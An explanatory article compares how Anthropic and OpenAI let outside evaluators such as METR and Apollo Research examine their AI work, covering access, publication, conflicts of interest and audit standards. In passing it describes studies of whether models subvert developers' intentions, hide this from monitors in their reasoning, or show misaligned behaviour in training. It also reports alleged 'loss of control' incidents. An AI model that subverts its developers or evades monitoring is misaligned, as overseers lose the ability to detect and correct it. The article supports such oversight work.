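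METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

These terms do more to protect METR's conclusions than to help readers check them. For example, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so readers had to take that evidence on trust.

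Evaluators who work with Anthropic fall into three tiers. Those in the first investigate narrow questions with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and they need its approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier adds access like an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

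SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, before deciding what Accenture could see or how it would report. Accenture will work mainly through Faculty, its specialist AI business.

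Anthropic starts new evaluators with less access so that it can find out whether they keep secrets and have the necessary skills. This is sensible, but it also lets Anthropic decide who moves up. An evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic while it is still in the tier where Anthropic must approve its reports. Of the three evaluators in the table, only METR clearly has the editorial freedom that Amodei promised. A dash in the table means the information is missing.

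| | METR | SecureBio | Accenture (Faculty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | — | — |
| Duration | — | One review, then a decision about further work | — |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | One chapter of the August risk report | Tests of models, their alignment and their safeguards, including simulated attacks |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | What Anthropic chooses to provide | Undecided when Reuters reported in October |
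| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as with a colleague, except on the three excluded subjects | — | — |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval | Probably needs approval, as a new evaluator |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may criticise them | Part of the approval | — |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | — | Anthropic pays for the first phase |

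### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, Transluce, which develops ways to examine AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI promises them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

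Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. An Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect it in the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list any questions it could not assess.

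METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't agreed on the test's scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests are adequate. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. OpenAI describes its researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings, so Goodfire seems closer to a specialist contractor than an outside assessor. It will also publish some of what it learns, however.

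| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 | — | — | — |
| Duration | 4 months | — | 6 weeks; about 8 more planned for early 2027 | — |
| Scope | Whether models subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | One large training run; a test of monitoring if both sides agree on its scope | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Analysis of models during training |
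| Systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | "Deep access", without details |
| Talking to employees | Approved contacts; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | — | Approved researchers | — |
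| Publication | Two reports | Findings | Findings, except results about internal-only models | Some findings as the work proceeds |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Funding | — | METR takes no payment | — | — |

Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Outsiders know least about these models, so its public report may be missing the results they need most.

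### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo may publish information from its discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose the developer of M, the imaginary model, has the same rule. An engineer tells an assessor that staff turned off part of M's monitoring for a weekend because it was slowing down a training run that executives wanted finished. The company refuses to confirm this. The assessor then finds system logs showing a gap in monitoring from Friday to Monday and can publish that finding. The logs don't show why the gap occurred, so the assessor can't publish the engineer's explanation. Readers will learn that part of the monitoring was off, and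 perhaps that the company declined to confirm something, but not that staff turned it off to speed up a training run for executives.

A rule like this is reasonable because employees can misremember events or repeat gossip, and a careless assessor could present one person's complaint as established fact. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports OpenAI's reply that assessors have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally.

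But the rule gives the company the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, such as who objected to a decision and who overruled them. Asking for confirmation could also expose the employee. If only three approved contacts knew about the weekend, the company could easily work out who had talked.

Financial auditors also ask a company's managers to confirm facts in writing, but under American auditing standards this statement supports the other evidence and cannot replace it. If managers refuse to provide the required statement, the auditor can't give the accounts a clean opinion. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is a weaker protection, because a reader may not understand how serious the undisclosed matter is.

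### Narrow questions and approved contacts

Thezvi's main criticism is that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, since it would include information about how test results affect decisions to release models. OpenAI and Transluce have so far only said they intend to do it.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is less extensive than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom thezvi quotes, called METR's assignment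 "extremely narrow", but thought the four collaborations were reasonable as long as OpenAI treats them as a first step.

A narrow question can get a more definite answer than a broad one. If Apollo found one clear attempt, it would disprove the claim that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use. A team asked to judge OpenAI's "safety culture" might write a longer report with a less definite answer. But readers may mistake a good result on one training run for a good result for the whole company.

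Limits on conversation are harder to defend. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to OpenAI's Slack messages. The two are probably Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their work mention researchers who can provide context. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

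OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which helps when an assessor knows whom to ask for. It is less useful when an employee knows about a problem the assessor has never heard of, because the employee must then approach the assessor and let the company find out about the conversation. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of information, which may make employees even less likely to approach assessors.

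Unlimited access to Slack would expose assessors to customer data, legal advice and private conversations, but companies could let them search the channels staff use for safety reviews and incidents. Messages there could show whether on-call staff understood an alert, which a model's transcripts cannot.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, said that in the week he left, assessors and OpenAI were in a meeting negotiating small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he said nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both have a dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can check that the published terms fall well short of the pledge.

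OpenAI also argued that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both points may be true, but the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because Altman himself had set what an employee can see as the standard.

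### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters who chooses the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Some plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed rate from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

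The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the plants. Measuring smoke is also easier to repeat than judging whether a model is hiding its intentions. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that professional pride alone will keep evaluators honest.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies would be difficult at the moment because few organisations have the necessary skills. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably reflects the shortage. Clubic reports that Anthropic guards against leaks by separating the embedded team even from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. This is less restrictive than barring METR from working for a rival, but it makes it harder for METR to use what one team has learned to ask better questions at another company.

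Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They want independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. They also object to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

Accenture does not appear to meet that last condition. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work. Over the next five years, Accenture and Anthropic each plan to spend $1 billion or more on AI safety. A harsh report could therefore put much more than the evaluation fee at risk. This conflict of interest remains even though Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency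 were critical to the work.

Accounting had a similar problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's financial condition, and Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also put a committee of each company's directors, rather than its managers, in charge of hiring the auditor, and created a body to inspect the auditors themselves. AI companies could adopt the first two rules without waiting for a law.

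Anthropic acknowledges that the arrangements for funding evaluators are unsettled. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work, and thinks government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. A common fund would resemble the one in Gujarat, though somebody would still have to assign evaluators to companies.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, because both have links to the AI safety movement. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. But shared beliefs could lead METR and Anthropic to overlook the same things, and a check of METR's finances would not reveal this. METR has sharply criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence, which counts in its favour. A second evaluator with different connections would address the concern better than further assurances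 that METR is independent.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie to an AI company. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still want to please a possible buyer.

### Are six evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. Banks know their own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators place examiners inside the largest ones to find dangerous practices before they harm the public. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

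Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the arrangement counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that a small team with an employee's access also gets an employee's volume of documents. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the news as "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

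Six evaluators could probably find out whether carelessness was common, but would usually miss a single disastrous decision. Suppose that M's developer makes 2,000 decisions covered by its safety rules in four months, and that each evaluator can examine about two a week in depth. Together they would examine roughly 200. If staff broke the rules in 20 of the 2,000 cases, a random sample of 200 would include at least one breach about 88% of the time. If staff broke the rules only once, the sample would include that breach 10% of the time.

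This calculation works only if the evaluators can draw a random sample from a complete list. If the company chooses the 200 cases or doesn't record some decisions, the percentages are invalid. Evaluators can use AI to read more documents, but Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that AI analyses in the Hugging Face investigation were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

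More staff would not guarantee success either. In early 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, ten times as many people as METR has at Anthropic. They did not stop trades that lost the bank at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left data about these trades out of its regular reports, and that the examiners had not noticed or pursued the omission. The examiners had legal authority, but they still depended too much on what the bank chose to send.

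The examiners differ from METR more in their legal powers than in their number. They have a right to see a bank's records and can question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic chose to invite METR, which can criticise the company in public but can't make it do anything.

Bank examiners also have an advantage with privileged documents, because American law lets a bank show legal advice to its supervisor without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue. No comparable law covers METR, which makes Anthropic's refusal to share such material easier to understand. Congress could extend the same protection to documents shared with AI evaluators, with little harm to anyone else.

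Banks largely pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, so an examination can still be sound when the examined company pays for it. Whether the company can choose a more lenient examiner matters more. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status and moved from supervision by the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Bank of America bought the failing lender the next year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

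METR has one important advantage for outsiders over a bank examiner, which is that it can publish what it finds. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and banks generally may not publish them either, so the public relies on the regulator to act on the findings. METR has no regulator to enforce its findings, so it has to rely largely on publication to get problems addressed. The bank comparison therefore fits the evaluator's daily work inside the company fairly well, but not what happens when the evaluator finds something wrong.

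### What a full audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes a more demanding examination called frontier AI auditing. In such an audit, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

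The second half of that definition separates an audit from most embedded work. An auditor needs a standard, such as a safety framework or a legal rule, to judge what counts as passing, while an evaluator can explore a model and report something worrying without one. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover internal use of models, information security and the way a company makes safety decisions. OpenAI's agreements cover some internal use and monitoring, but mostly not how the company makes those decisions.

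OpenAI has tended to use a narrower idea of outside assessment. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. This covers the first half of the definition, but only for claims about models, and it leaves out whether staff followed the company's rules.

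Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. They recommend this level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, auditors check continuously and can detect deception by the company, which would give enough assurance to support an international treaty.

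The 24-hour rule for M, under which testers get a new model a day before most staff, shows how each higher level of audit leaves the auditor with less to take on trust. In a basic audit, the auditor asks for a list of new models and compares when testing began with when other staff first used each one. In a more demanding audit, the auditor builds the list independently from records of computing use, in case staff forgot a model or left it out. At the highest level, the auditor also needs a way to detect false entries in those records.

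By this measure, METR's arrangement at Anthropic probably gives more access than a basic audit but is weaker because METR has no published standard to apply to Anthropic's practices. Anthropic's promised outside check of its procedural commitments is closer to an audit in this respect. The two would work well together, because someone who has spent months in the company will have a better idea which records to ask for.

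The paper also warns that audits can become a box-ticking exercise, and that the supply of competent auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality. Companies' internal auditors could do some of the routine preparation, though outside auditors would still need to test that work.

### What laws and pledges require

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had followed their own safety protocols. The legislature removed the requirement before passing the law.

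Illinois's SB 315 appears to take up the same idea, with regular outside audits of large developers. An audit against a company's published framework would directly test whether the company followed it, but any weakness in the framework, such as vague wording, would also weaken the audit.

Two Californian proposals take other approaches. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. Certifiers would mainly have tested companies against the certifiers' own standards, so certification would have shown more about whether a company's practices were adequate than about whether it followed its internal rules. Certifiers competing for customers could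 also have attracted them by being lenient, as the Countrywide case suggests.

AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. That could have helped a company's directors, or the public, avoid a bad auditor. But the bill would not have required any developer to undergo an audit, so by itself it would not have tested any company's process.

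The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026, is a voluntary, one-page document. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. Anthropic describes the commitment as a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could apparently keep the pledge by having someone test its models without checking whether the company follows its own rules.

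OpenAI has already connected its four agreements to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the assessments support its commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Thezvi thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord. If so, a company can meet the accord without letting anyone audit a release decision.

Meanwhile, California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety and accountability. These are allegations, and METR's study of a single training run could not confirm or refute that count. The state's lawyers can use discovery to demand incident records and internal messages, including messages from employees no assessor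 is allowed to meet.
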